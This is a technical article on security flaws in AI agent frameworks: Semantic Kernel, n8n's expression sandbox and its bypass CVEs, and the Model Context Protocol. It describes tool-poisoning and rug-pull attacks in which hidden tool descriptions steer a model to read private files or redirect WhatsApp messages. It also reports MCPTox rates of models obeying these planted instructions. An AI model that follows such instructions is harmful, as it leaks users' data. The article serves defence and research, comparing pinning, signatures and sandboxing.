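Teams that can't upgrade .NET can use Semantic Kernel's function invocation filter, which is unrelated to the search filter. As Microsoft (2024) explains, the framework runs this filter each time an agent invokes a function, so the filter can refuse a transfer to or from an unapproved path.

Upgrading also doesn't show whether someone exploited a flaw earlier. Microsoft advises teams to find out when each agent ran a vulnerable version and to search the host's logs from that period for unexpected programs or connections that the agent started. If they find any, they should treat the host as compromised and replace every credential the agent could access.

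### Is every argument an attacker's?

Microsoft draws a general rule from the two flaws: "Any tool parameter the model can influence must be treated as attacker-controlled input." Like others, it compares the problem to database injection on early websites. It also argues that in both cases the model worked as designed when it turned a request into a tool call, and that the fault lay in the code that trusted the result.

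The rule extends to the model's output a precaution that Semantic Kernel already applied to its input. In an August post on prompt injection, Microsoft (2024) announced that the framework would treat text going into a prompt as unsafe by default and encode it. The framework took no comparable precaution with the city that the model returned, even though it could contain the same attacker's words.

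Both flaws support the rule, which takes little work to follow when the argument is simple. A developer who assumed that an attacker chooses the city would have kept it out of the source text, which would also have fixed the search for L'Aquila. Biotrackr's date check already works this way. The developer also doesn't have to estimate how often a model will follow an injected instruction, which depends on the model and changes with each new version. The claim that the model isn't at fault is slightly overstated, since a model that refused the injected instruction would have stopped these attacks. But developers can't count on that refusal, and Microsoft itself recommends watching for attacks at the model as well as on the host.

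The rule helps less when a harmful argument looks exactly like a legitimate one. A hotel search can accept any real city, but when a tool pays invoices, a valid account number may belong to the supplier or to a thief, and checking its format cannot reveal which. The developer then has to limit what the tool may do, for instance by restricting payments to accounts the company has already approved, or ask a person to confirm each payment. If the argument is a program, as in PandasAI, treating it as attacker-controlled means running it in a sandbox.

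The rule also assumes that developers know which parameters the model can influence. They did not know this for the download helper, because a mistaken annotation had exposed it to the model. Even a careful review of every intended tool would have missed the helper, but it would have appeared in the list of tools that the framework sends to the model. A test can compare that list with the one the developers meant to send.

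Microsoft (2026) reported another flaw in June, this time in AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface for its AutoGen agent framework. A web page opened in an agent's browser could connect to a service on the same machine and give it a command to run, because the service trusted connections from its own machine. The model only had to open the page. The command then went directly from the page to the service, bypassing the model and its tool arguments. Microsoft's developers required authentication and stopped accepting the command from the connecting page, which fixed the flaw before it reached a published package. In the post, Microsoft repeats its rule about tool parameters, but also advises developers to require authentication for sensitive local services and to run the agent's browser under a different identity from their own.

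## n8n: expressions typed by users and run on the server

n8n is a program for automating routine office work by passing data between other services. A user builds a workflow out of steps, which n8n calls nodes. One step might receive a web form, the next look up the sender in a customer database, and a third post a message to the sales team. Steps can also call language models, so many companies now use n8n to build AI agents. They run it on their own servers or rent it from n8n's maker as a cloud service.

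n8n lets users write JavaScript expressions, which the server evaluates each time a workflow runs. It runs this code by design, whereas Semantic Kernel turned the name of a city into code by mistake. Between December 2025 and February 2026, three critical flaws in this feature of n8n became public. Each allowed a user with permission to edit a workflow to run commands on the server.

### Putting an email address into lower case

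A field in a workflow step can hold a fixed value or an expression. n8n's *Expressions versus data nodes* recommends expressions for setting a single value from existing data, such as formatting a date or doing simple arithmetic. Without expressions, the user would need an extra step for every small change, or a script in the Code node, which is meant for longer JavaScript and Python programs.

Suppose a company's sign-up form starts a workflow that looks each person up in a customer list. The list stores email addresses in lower case, but people type them however they like. The user who builds the workflow therefore puts this expression in the email field of the lookup step:

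`{{ $json.email.toLowerCase() }}`

The double braces mark the text as an expression. `$json` stands for the data from the previous step, `email` selects the address, and `toLowerCase()` converts it to lowercase.

1. On Monday, the user types the expression. The editor runs in the user's browser and immediately shows a preview of the result.
2. The user publishes the workflow, which fixes the text of the expression. Before version 2.0 there was no separate publishing step, and saving an active workflow put the change live at once.
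3. On Thursday, a stranger enters `Maria.Lopez@Example.com` in the form. n8n starts the workflow and passes the address along.
4. The server evaluates the expression, gets `maria.lopez@example.com` and searches the list for it.

The expression in this example was written three days before the data arrived, so a colleague could have read it on Tuesday. In PandasAI, the model wrote its program after the question arrived. The stranger's address reaches the n8n expression as the value of a variable, not as part of its source text, so an apostrophe in the address does no harm. The main risk comes from the expression's author, because n8n accepts far more JavaScript than this example needs.

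### A sanitiser in the server's own process

The n8n server runs on Node.js, which executes JavaScript outside a browser. Until 2026, the server by default evaluated expressions in the same process that runs the workflows. A sanitiser was supposed to keep the expressions harmless by inspecting and rewriting them before they ran. *n8n Sandbox Escape* (Cohen, 2026), a report for the company Pillar Security, describes the sanitiser's five stages.

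1. The server gives the expression a selected set of built-in objects and withholds others, such as the function that runs text as code.
2. It parses the expression into a syntax tree.
3. It rewrites certain functions so that they cannot reach the global object, which leads to the rest of the running program.
4. It checks the names of properties against a blocklist. A property is a named part of an object, like `email` in the example.
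5. It turns the tree back into code and runs it.

As in Python, an expression that can access the wrong property may use an ordinary value to reach functions that read files or start programs.

An expression that got past the sanitiser had the same access as the host process. n8n encrypts the passwords and access keys for all the services its workflows use and stores them in its database, but the process also holds the decryption key. Cohen's team obtained this key and could then decrypt every stored credential, including those for databases, cloud accounts and language-model providers. Cohen also describes a less visible attack, in which the intruder changes the address n8n uses to contact a model provider. Every prompt and answer then passes through the intruder's server while the workflows keep working normally.

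On n8n's cloud service, the team found that the process could contact internal services, including one that manages secrets. But the container ran without administrator rights, and n8n had blocked the address from which cloud machines fetch their own credentials.

### Three flaws in one winter

| Flaw | Public since | Severity (out of 10) | Fixed in | What the sanitiser missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
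| CVE-2025-68613 | 19 December 2025 | 9.9 | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 | A way from the expression to the surrounding Node.js program |
| CVE-2026-25049 | 4 February 2026 | 10 | 1.123.17, 2.5.2 | Other ways of writing operations that it blocked |
| CVE-2026-27577 | February 2026 | 9.4 | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 | Not stated in the advisory |

The earliest of the three flaws had been in n8n since version 0.211.0. GCVE's *n8n Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Expression Injection* (2025) attributes it to an execution context "not sufficiently isolated from the underlying runtime" and describes the fix only as additional safeguards. In the same record, NVD scored the flaw lower, at 8.8, because it counted only damage to n8n itself. Since n8n exists to connect other systems and holds their passwords, the higher score seems more realistic.

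Cohen's team first bypassed the sanitiser on 21 December, two days after that disclosure. JavaScript lets a programmer write the name of a property after a dot, between ordinary quotation marks, or between backticks (`). The sanitiser checked only the first two forms. It also rewrote functions in the traditional notation but not those in the newer, shorter "arrow" notation. Together, these gaps let the team reach objects outside the expression and run a command on the server.

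n8n deployed a repair on 23 December that covered backticks, and replaced the secrets on its cloud service. A day later the team got past it. The sanitiser inspected property names only where code read or set a property directly. JavaScript also has standard functions that change a property and take its name as an ordinary argument, and the sanitiser did not inspect arguments. According to Cohen, version 2.4.0 fixed this in January. n8n's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *n8n Has Expression Escape Vulnerability Leading to RCE*, gives 2.5.2 and 1.123.17 instead, so administrators should go by the later versions.

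The advisory for CVE-2026-27577, reproduced in Corgea's *n8n*, describes the flaw in the same words as the previous advisory, as additional exploits found after CVE-2025-68613. The score of 9.4 comes from Anti-Abuse, a security news site. n8n switched to a newer version of the scoring scale during this period, so the small differences between the three scores mean little.

### Repairing a filter case by case

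The December repair blocked the exact notation that Cohen had reported, but the sanitiser still had to recognise a forbidden operation in every form that JavaScript allows. Cohen lists several other standard functions that could have served the same purpose as the one the team used.

Cohen wrote in February that version 2.4.0 had addressed the architectural problem and not just the symptoms. This was too optimistic, as a new bypass, CVE-2026-27577, followed within weeks. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-65591* describes another, in the part of the sanitiser that handles property names computed while the expression runs. n8n fixed it in versions 1.123.64, 2.29.8 and 2.30.1.

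SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86083* describes a later flaw, in which an expression could replace a built-in function that n8n used afterwards to put text safely between quotation marks. n8n then compiled the attacker's text as code. The expression and n8n's own code shared one set of built-in functions, so the expression could change how n8n worked without naming a dangerous object. Versions 1.123.76, 2.37.7 and 2.38.2 fix this by keeping a private copy of the function for n8n's own use.

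People found so many flaws partly because the sanitiser was getting more attention. After the December disclosure showed that it could be broken, more people probably tried to break it, and other software might look as bad under the same scrutiny. The quick repairs were worth making, since public exploits were already circulating. But the maintainers could not have finished securing the sanitiser with such repairs, because they had no way of knowing when they had closed the last gap.

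Semantic Kernel could switch to a list of permitted syntax because a search filter needs only a small part of Python. n8n's users had been writing expressions for years and relied on much more of JavaScript, so a comparably strict list would have broken many existing workflows.

### Exposed servers and evidence of attacks

Several organisations that scan the internet have counted n8n servers.

| Date | Count | What it measures |
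|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 103,476 | "Potentially vulnerable" servers |
| Early February 2026 | Over 24,700 | Reachable servers without the patch |
| 16 March 2026 | 71,537 | Reachable servers, patched or not |

The largest figure, from Censys' *December 22 Advisory*, is the least informative about the flaw, because the main search Censys published with it matches n8n servers of any version. The February figure comes from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans for vulnerable machines, as quoted by Anti-Abuse. It is the best estimate of the three for unpatched servers, with about 12,300 in North America and 7,800 in Europe. The March count is in Intel 471's *Zerobot botnet exploits critical vulnerability impacting n8n AI orchestration platform*. None of these scans cover servers reachable only from inside a company's network, where an employee or an intruder could still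 exploit the flaws.

On 11 March 2026, CISA added CVE-2025-68613 to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2025-68613* lists 25 March as the binding deadline for US federal agencies to act. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it was the first n8n flaw in the catalogue. CISA adds flaws based on evidence of exploitation, but it published no details of the attacks, and the entry lists use in ransomware as unknown.

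*Zerobot Malware Targets n8n Automation Platform* (Lefton, 2026) provides the most detailed first-hand evidence. Lefton's team at Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, runs decoy servers that record attacks. In mid-January 2026, these servers recorded Zerobot, a network of hijacked machines, trying to install its malware through n8n. Such networks usually target cameras and home routers, which give an intruder much less than a server that holds many company credentials.

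Lefton identifies the attempts as attacks on CVE-2025-68613, but the request reproduced in the report contains a workflow with n8n's Execute Command node, which is designed to run commands on the server, and no expression. If the node was enabled, an attacker who could submit that workflow would not need the expression flaw. The report is therefore strong evidence that criminals were targeting n8n, but weaker evidence that they were using this flaw. CISA's additions to the flaw's public record cite the same report, so the catalogue entry may depend partly on it.

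### Does a login make the code trustworthy?

All three flaws required an account with permission to create or edit workflows. For administrators who cannot upgrade at once, the advisories recommend limiting that permission to "fully trusted users" and restricting what the n8n process can do. If administrators already trust every workflow editor with the server, the flaws add little risk.

This argument has some merit on older servers. Before version 2.0, n8n enabled the Execute Command node by default, so an editor could run commands without exploiting a flaw. The argument still holds for one person automating their own work on their own machine, as it does for the analyst using PandasAI alone on a laptop.

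The view that every editor is entitled to everything on the server became harder to defend when n8n changed its defaults. n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes* says that version 2.0 disables the Execute Command node and limits the steps that handle files to a single folder. The stable release was due on 15 December 2025, four days before the first flaw became public. From then on, n8n treated running commands as something an ordinary editor should not be able to do, but the expression flaws still made it possible. n8n's enterprise edition also lets administrators decide which project roles may use certain secrets, which would make little sense if every editor were entitled to all of them.

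A company that shares one n8n server across departments may trust someone in marketing to edit a newsletter workflow, but not to read the finance department's database password from the same n8n process. The problem is larger on n8n's cloud, where anyone can become an editor by opening an account. Cohen says that one malicious customer might have been able to reach other customers' data. The team found a way to contact shared internal services but does not report reading another customer's data, so this remains unproven.

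The plainest objection is that accounts can be stolen, and the server cannot distinguish a trusted colleague from someone using that colleague's password. Some attacks don't require a password at all. TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* describes CVE-2026-21858, which allowed a takeover without logging in and still affected nearly 60,000 servers when the article appeared. *Tag Archives*, a page on a security blog, notes that some public exploits combine this flaw with the first expression flaw.

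Another flaw, in n8n's forms, let people without an account supply an expression. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-27493*, this worked only with an unusual form that an attacker would have to know about or find by chance. The flaw alone exposed only the data available to expressions, but combined with a way past the sanitiser, it could have let the attacker run commands on the server. n8n fixed it in the same versions as CVE-2026-27577.

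With **imported workflows**, the person who saves an expression didn't write it. People share n8n workflows as templates, and an honest editor can import one that contains a harmful expression. A reader could easily miss it. In Cohen's demonstration, the team hid its code in the middle of a long, otherwise working expression, in a workflow that scored sales enquiries. The clerk in the invoice example could vouch for the short date rule he or she typed, but an editor who imports forty steps from a public collection probably can't vouch for them.

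Code written by models raises the same difficulty. n8n's AI Transform node has generated JavaScript from a plain-language request, such as grouping purchases by customer, and run it as part of the workflow. The person editing the workflow is trusted but may not be able to read the code. If a model reads a web page or document while drafting a workflow, a prompt injection in that text could influence the expressions the model writes.

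Limiting who may edit workflows is sensible because it reduces the number of people who can do harm. But it only controls who can save an expression, and the danger also depends on who wrote it. On most shared installations the server can't verify that the author is trustworthy, so an authenticated user's expression still counts as untrusted code. The advisories partly support this view, since they describe restricted editing as a short-term measure that does not fully remove the risk.

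### Expressions in a separate JavaScript engine

n8n has since replaced the sanitiser as its main defence. n8n's *Expression engine* describes the current default on the server, called `vm`, which runs expressions in a V8 isolate. This is an instance of the V8 JavaScript engine with its own memory heap and built-in objects, sharing no objects with other instances. An expression that replaces a built-in function therefore changes only its own copy, and CVE-2026-86083 did not affect this engine. Socket's *@n8n/expression-runtime* shows that n8n built it on isolated-vm, an open-source library for creating such isolates.

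Each sandbox may use up to 128 MiB of memory, and each evaluation may take up to five seconds. These limits also stop accidents, such as an expression that never finishes. A simple expression, such as one that converts an email address to lower case, needs much less memory and time.

The new engine became the default in versions 2.35.0 and 1.123.73. The old one, now called `legacy`, is still available, but n8n has deprecated it and plans to remove it. An administrator who upgrades but keeps the `legacy` setting still depends on the sanitiser. The browser editor uses the old engine by default, so previews run without isolation from the rest of the page. A harmful expression in an imported workflow might then interfere with the session of whoever opens it. n8n strongly recommends switching the editor to a separate engine called QuickJS, available since version 2.41.0.

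Isolation has not ended the flaws, although the one n8n disclosed in July 2026 was less severe. It was again in the code that passes data across the boundary. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (2026) explains that an expression could get a reference to one of the host's built-in objects while reading an element of a list. By altering that object, the expression could disrupt the main n8n process and make the service unavailable. The severity vector records no loss of confidential data, whereas the earlier flaws exposed every credential. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.67, 2.31.5 and 2.32.1.

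Since version 2.43.0, administrators can also have n8n evaluate simple expressions directly, without a sandbox. The setting is off by default and applies only to expressions made up of a fixed set of operations, such as reading a field or comparing two values. If an expression contains anything outside this allowlist, n8n sends it to the configured engine, whereas Semantic Kernel's allowlist would reject it. n8n's list can therefore be strict without breaking workflows. n8n can also evaluate a sample of these expressions both ways and report any differences, to help reveal mistakes in the direct evaluator.

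### How the Code node runs

n8n runs scripts in the Code node through a separate system from expressions. Since version 2.0, it sends them to task runners, separate processes that execute a script and return the result. The same release blocked scripts from reading the server's environment variables, where administrators often keep secrets. It also stopped scripts from using a helper to evaluate expressions, because the runners' secure mode forbids running strings as code.

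n8n's announcement of version 2.0 described all of this as "secure by default". The changes left ordinary expressions in the main process, however, and the isolated engine did not become their default until at least seven months later. For that time, a one-line expression in a field had less isolation than a long script in a Code node, even though both could contain harmful JavaScript.

The announcement also says that Code node scripts run in isolated environments, but the degree of isolation depends on a setting. In internal mode, the default, the task runner is a child process on the same machine and under the same user account as n8n. n8n's *Set up task runners* calls this mode "insecure by design", because a script that escapes the runner's sandbox has the same access as n8n. In external mode, the runner runs in its own container. n8n recommends this mode for production and for any server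 with sensitive data, but the administrator must set up the extra container.

The effect of one flaw in the JavaScript runner's sandbox depended on the runner's mode. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27495 Detail*, a script that exploited the flaw in internal mode could take over the n8n host, while in external mode it might have affected other tasks on the same runner. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1, which also fixed CVE-2026-27577.

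n8n 3.0, in early access, tightens several of these settings. n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes* lists a requirement to run self-hosted servers in Docker containers and a ban, by default, on community-made steps that n8n has not verified. The release removes the option to import a workflow from a web address, though people can still paste one in or load it from a file. It also removes the AI Transform node and the Code node's "Ask AI" tab. Administrators can convert existing AI Transform steps into Code nodes, which keep the JavaScript that the model wrote and run it in a task runner. Internal mode still works in 3.0, but n8n has deprecated it and logs a warning at startup.

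## Model Context Protocol: tool definitions that can change after approval

A tool that an agent gets over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can change at any time, unlike an n8n expression, which stays the same once its author has published the workflow. Whoever runs the MCP server controls both the tool's definition and its code, so either can change weeks after the user approved the tool, and the agent may not detect the change.

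Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits. An MCP client is the program a person works with, such as a chat application or code editor, and it connects a language model to tools from one or more servers. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, notes that these servers are usually programs people install on their own computers, though others run on another company's machines.

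### From the tool list to the call

Suppose the agent in the invoice example has to convert an invoice from euros to pounds. The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) describes the messages that pass between client and server.

1. The client requests the list of tools from the exchange-rate server.
2. The server replies with a definition of each tool. Besides the name, description and input schema, this may have an output schema and annotations, which are hints about how the tool behaves.
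3. The client puts the definitions in the model's input, next to the clerk's request.
4. The model chooses the exchange-rate tool and fills in the arguments, such as "EUR" and a date.
5. The client sends the call. The server runs its own code and returns the rate, which the client adds to the model's input.

A server's list of tools can change between requests. The server may notify its clients of a change, but the notice contains no details, so the client has to request the list again. Since the July 2026 version, clients now receive these notices only if they subscribe, and each list comes with a hint about how long the client may keep its copy (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the specification's example, this is five minutes.

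The notice helps keep clients up to date, but it doesn't protect them from a dishonest operator, who can change a definition without sending a notice.

### Text, schemas and start-up commands

The description is the part of a tool definition that most affects what runs, because it influences which tools the model chooses and what code it writes. For example, the specification recommends that a shopping tool's description state how long a basket lasts, so that the model can take this into account.

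Software on the client also processes the schema. Some agents have the model write a program that calls the tools, and a generator can use the schemas to build the function that the program needs for each tool. If the generator pastes names from a schema straight into source text, a crafted name can become code, much as the city name did in Semantic Kernel. The specification recommends, but does not require, that tool names contain only letters, digits and three punctuation marks. JSON Schema, the format MCP uses for schemas, accepts any text as a parameter name. Some agent products also accept Python written by the user as part of the definition.

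The specification lets a server mark a parameter in a tool's schema so that the client copies its value into an HTTP header, where network equipment can read it. A line break in the header's name might let the server add other headers. The specification therefore forbids line breaks in these names, and clients that connect over HTTP must exclude any tool that breaks this rule.

Local servers add a more direct route to execution, because the client has to start each one by running a command from its settings. In the test set-up of *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), for instance, one command uses `npx`, a launcher for JavaScript packages, to run a server that gives access to files. Whoever writes such a command chooses a program that will run on the user's computer, even though the command is not part of the definition that the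 server sends.

Some clients can install a local server when the user clicks a link. Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, describes how an attacker could put a harmful command behind such a link, and how some clients would run it without showing it to the user. The proposal, which now has final status, requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact command with all its arguments, warn the user and wait for approval. Delimarsky acknowledges that people may still approve a harmful command, especially one that looks legitimate. The program can also change while the command stays the same. If the command names a package but no version, the publisher's next release may run under the old approval.

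CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote, allowed a malicious server to run commands without using a tool definition. The mcp-remote program connects clients designed for local servers to remote ones. According to MCPowered's *MCP security best practices*, a malicious server could supply a crafted address for the login page. The package that mcp-remote used to open web pages passed this address to the operating system's command shell, which could run part of it as a command. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. The attack did not involve a model, so neither a more cautious model nor a careful reading of the tool descriptions would have prevented it.

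### Two demonstrations from April 2025

In April 2025 Invariant Labs, a security company, published two demonstrations of attacks through tool descriptions. Willison describes both.

In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model. Willison describes an example in which the tool adds two numbers. The instructions are for the model to read a private settings file and pass its contents to the tool in an extra argument. The tool sends the contents to an attacker and returns the correct sum. The model receives the whole description, but clients don't normally display it, so the user sees only a tool that adds correctly.

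In the other demonstration, Invariant Labs connected a client to a legitimate server for sending and reading WhatsApp messages and to a malicious server that offered a fact of the day. The malicious server later replaced its harmless definition with one containing instructions for the model to redirect outgoing messages and include the user's message history. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, adds that the switch came after the server's second use. People call this kind of change a rug pull.

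The model sent the stolen text through the legitimate WhatsApp tool, so the fact-of-the-day tool didn't have to send anything itself. The client asked the user to confirm the message, but the stolen text was outside the visible part of the window. Willison also points out that an ordinary WhatsApp message with similar instructions might have the same effect without a malicious server, so even perfect control over tool definitions would leave other routes for prompt injection.

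### How often models follow a poisoned description

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works. They collected 353 real tools from 45 public MCP servers and used language models to help write poisoned definitions, which they checked by hand. Each test gave the model the server's real tools, one poisoned tool and a harmless request. An attack succeeded if the model called one of the real tools to carry out the instructions in the poisoned definition.

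The attacks took three forms. In the first, the user asked for something the poisoned tool was supposed to provide, such as the time, and the tool's description directed the model to call another tool first. These attacks succeeded in 36.7% of valid responses on average. In the second, the description presented the poisoned tool as a background check required before, for example, any file operation, and the rate was 26.7%. The third form was the most successful, at 46.7%. It changed only an argument, such as the recipient of an email, and left the model's choice of tool the same.

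The average attack success rate across all 20 model settings was 36.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 had the lowest, 5.1%. Models hardly ever refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the instructions.

The paper concludes that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Its results for Qwen3, which can run with or without a written reasoning stage, only partly support this.

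| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the rate at every model size. Size had no consistent effect, since the 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one and the largest did better than the 32-billion one.

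The attack's success also depended heavily on its wording. When Wang and colleagues moved instructions from an older benchmark's tool results into tool descriptions, almost none worked. The successful descriptions stated when to act and gave a plausible reason, which the older instructions lacked. The MCPTox attacks were not tuned to particular models, so a determined attacker might do better than these averages.

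The exact figures warrant some caution. The paper gives a total of 1,348 test cases, but the three groups in its table add up to 1,497. The tests recorded only which call the model tried to make, with no user there to stop it. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current models could be quite different. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling* tests clients rather than models, using four increasingly sophisticated attacks. This is useful because the client decides what the user sees and which calls need approval.

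### Is a description code?

Schneider argues in *Why MCP security is different* that tool descriptions "function as code" within the model's reasoning. One could object that a description isn't untrusted code, because no interpreter runs it and nearly two in three attacks in MCPTox failed.

The objection is right about the mechanism, but a description can still determine which code runs and with what arguments. In the WhatsApp demonstration, a legitimate function sent the messages as designed, but the planted text determined the recipient. When the agent writes its own programs, a description can influence any line.

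Sandboxing a poisoned tool achieves little if the tool never runs. The limits have to apply to the tools and programs that act on the instructions in its description. A description can't give an agent new powers, so a hidden instruction to read a file will fail if none of the agent's tools can read files.

Checking a tool description is harder in one respect than checking a program, because ordinary language has no syntax tree to search for forbidden operations. Wang and colleagues suggest scanning descriptions for suspicious commands, but legitimate descriptions also contain commands, such as an instruction to call one tool before another. They also suggest comparing each tool call with the user's request before running it, which seems more promising. If the user gave an email address and the call contains a different one, the client can stop the call regardless of what text caused the change.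 This works less well when the user left the choice to the model.

### Pinning, signatures and renewed approval

Pinning a definition lets a client detect changes by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data, and with a good method, changing even one character produces a different fingerprint.

1. When the user first adds a tool, the client shows the whole definition and asks for approval.
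2. The client computes the definition's hash and stores it with the names of the tool and the server.
3. Whenever the client loads the definition again, it computes a new hash and compares the two.
4. If they match, the client gives the model the exact copy it has just checked.
5. If they differ, the client withholds the tool, shows the user what has changed and asks again.

Step 4 prevents a check-to-use gap, in which the client checks one copy of the tool definition and then loads another. The hash has to cover the schemas as well as the main description, because a schema can describe each parameter, and an attacker can hide instructions in those descriptions.

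Pinning would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, but the calculator's description contained the instructions from the start, so pinning would have helped there only if the user had read and understood the text in step 1. Willison therefore wants clients to show users the original description and warn them if it changes.

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes adding signatures and version numbers to tool definitions. The tool's provider signs each definition with a secret key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. An impostor can copy a well-known tool's name and description but can't produce a valid signature without stealing the secret key. The client then compares the definition with the one the user approved earlier.

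| What the client finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| An invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| A tool it has not seen before | Asks the user |
| The approved version with the same content | Continues |
| The approved version with different content | Records possible tampering and asks again |
| A newer version | Asks again |
| An older version | Records a warning and follows its own policy |

A malicious provider can still sign a poisoned description with its own key. This can be easy to miss because Bhatt and colleagues use "tool poisoning" mainly for impersonation, whereas Wang and colleagues use it for hidden instructions. Bhatt and colleagues also propose checking each call against a policy that considers factors such as the user's location and earlier calls. They published a demonstration implementation but no measurements of how well it stops attacks or how much it slows an agent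 down.

Renewed approval works only if someone reads the request. Providers often change descriptions for harmless reasons, such as fixing a typo, and a user who has approved ten such fixes may approve the eleventh change without looking. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that these requests need careful design. Showing only the changed words would help, and a company could have an administrator review each change once for everyone.

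### The same hash on Monday and Friday

A hash of a tool's definition covers only the definition, so it can't detect changes to the tool's code. With a remote server, that code runs on another company's machine, and the client never receives it. Suppose the exchange-rate tool accepts a currency and an amount and returns a value in pounds. Between Monday and Friday, the company that runs it changes the code, but the market rate stays the same.

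| | Monday | Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "Converts an amount to pounds" | "Converts an amount to pounds" |
| Input | Currency and amount | Currency and amount |
| Hash of the definition | Matches the approved one | Matches the approved one |
| What the server does | Converts at the market rate | Stores the request, converts and deducts 2% |
| Result for €1,000 | £860.00 | £842.80 |

The client compares the hashes on Friday and correctly finds that the definition has not changed. But the clerk's total is wrong, and the company now keeps a record of the invoices. The server could also return text containing instructions for the model, and the hash would still match.

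Bhatt and colleagues partly address this by including in the tool definition a hash of the server's API contract, which describes the requests a service accepts and the replies it gives. Adding a field to the reply would then change the definition's hash. But in this example the contract also stays the same, since the tool still takes a currency and an amount and returns a number.

The ETDI paper's example of a rug pull has the same difficulty. In it, a wallpaper tool starts to search the user's documents after its provider changes the code but keeps the old version number. ETDI requires a new version for any change in what a tool does, but a dishonest provider has no reason to declare the change, and the client can't detect it if the contract stays the same.

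The NSA warns that a server users already trust can change its behaviour without triggering a review. It recommends local servers for private data and a proxy that restricts outgoing connections. When the server runs locally, the client or an administrator can also pin a hash of the server program. This reveals changes to the program, but not to code it downloads while running.

### A design that starts from the tool's code

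Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, start from the code instead. Their design, from Brown University, aims to determine what a tool can do and then limit that separately for each call.

The main example is a tool that writes text to a file. Its description is accurate but omits that the tool also sends usage statistics over the network, including the size of the text. This hardly matters on an open-source project, but on a confidential one it could leak information, even if the tool's developer meant no harm.

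1. The tool's developer runs an analyser that examines the code without executing it. The analyser looks for functions that access files or the network and produces a summary, which the paper calls a synopsis. In this case the summary lists both writing files and sending data.
2. The analyser can't know which file the tool will write, because the path arrives with the call. The developer therefore wraps the file-writing function in a small sandbox that checks the path at that moment.
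3. The developer runs the analyser again. It checks that the file access goes through the sandbox and that the tool's code can't alter the sandbox's rules.
4. When a client connects, the server sends it the summary. Before each call, the client compares the summary with a policy for the current task, such as "write only in the project folder" and "send nothing over the network if the project is confidential".
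5. If the policy permits the call, the client sends it with the rules that the sandbox should apply.

The sandboxes have to be this small because a server may handle several requests at once, each with different rules. A single sandbox around the whole server would have to apply the same rules to all of them.

The analyser checks every path the program could take, including some that never occur in practice, so it will reject some harmless code, as the Linux verifier for eBPF does. The sandboxes reduce this problem, since the design no longer has to reject a tool just because it might write to the wrong folder.

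Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on a server with tools for programmers. They recorded sessions with two Claude models, then replayed the sessions to test every form of protection on the same calls. Each of the three scenarios had an acceptable and a harmful variant.

- The agent saves an access key in the project folder and edits a start-up file elsewhere. In the harmful variant, it guesses the wrong folder for the key.
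- The agent works on confidential code. In the harmful variant, a tool secretly sends usage statistics.
- The agent copies a settings file into a project and publishes the project on GitHub. In the harmful variant, the file contains a secret key.

| Protection | Acceptable variants allowed | Harmful variants blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
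| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The results show that the combination can work, but they come from only six cases, chosen by the designers, so they don't establish how often it would work in ordinary use. The prototype also received a suitable policy for every task. Writing these policies may be the hardest part, since a person or program has to recognise that a settings file contains a secret. Adam and colleagues suggest that a language model could write them, but this would bring back some of the uncertainty that the rest of the design avoids.

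The prototype works only with tools written in Rust, a language whose strict rules make programs easier to analyse. Many MCP servers use Python or JavaScript, where the analyser would probably reject more harmless tools. The analyser also can't follow a tool's actions into shell commands, databases or web services. Developers have to rewrite their tools to use the sandboxes, although the paper suggests that the sandboxes could replace standard functions with little effort.

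For a remote server, the client needs proof that the server is running the program the developer analysed. The full design relies on remote attestation, in which special hardware in the server provides this proof. This would stop the exchange-rate company from secretly replacing its program with one that also stored requests. A program that made the 2% deduction might still pass if the company submitted it for analysis, because the analyser checks what a program accesses, not whether its answers are right.

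### What the specification requires of clients

The July 2026 specification distinguishes between things that clients must do and things that they should do, which are recommendations.

| Clients must | Clients should |
|---|---|
| Treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Show which tools the model can use and when it uses them |
| Leave out tools with invalid header settings, when using the web connection | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations |
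| Show the full command and get approval before a one-click installation (from Delimarsky's proposal) | Show the arguments before sending a call |
| | Check results before giving them to the model |
| | Set time limits and keep a log of calls |

The protocol's rules for tools do not require a client to pin definitions, compare a new definition with the approved one, or ask for approval again after a change. They require caution about annotations but not about descriptions, even though hidden instructions in descriptions are the better-known danger.

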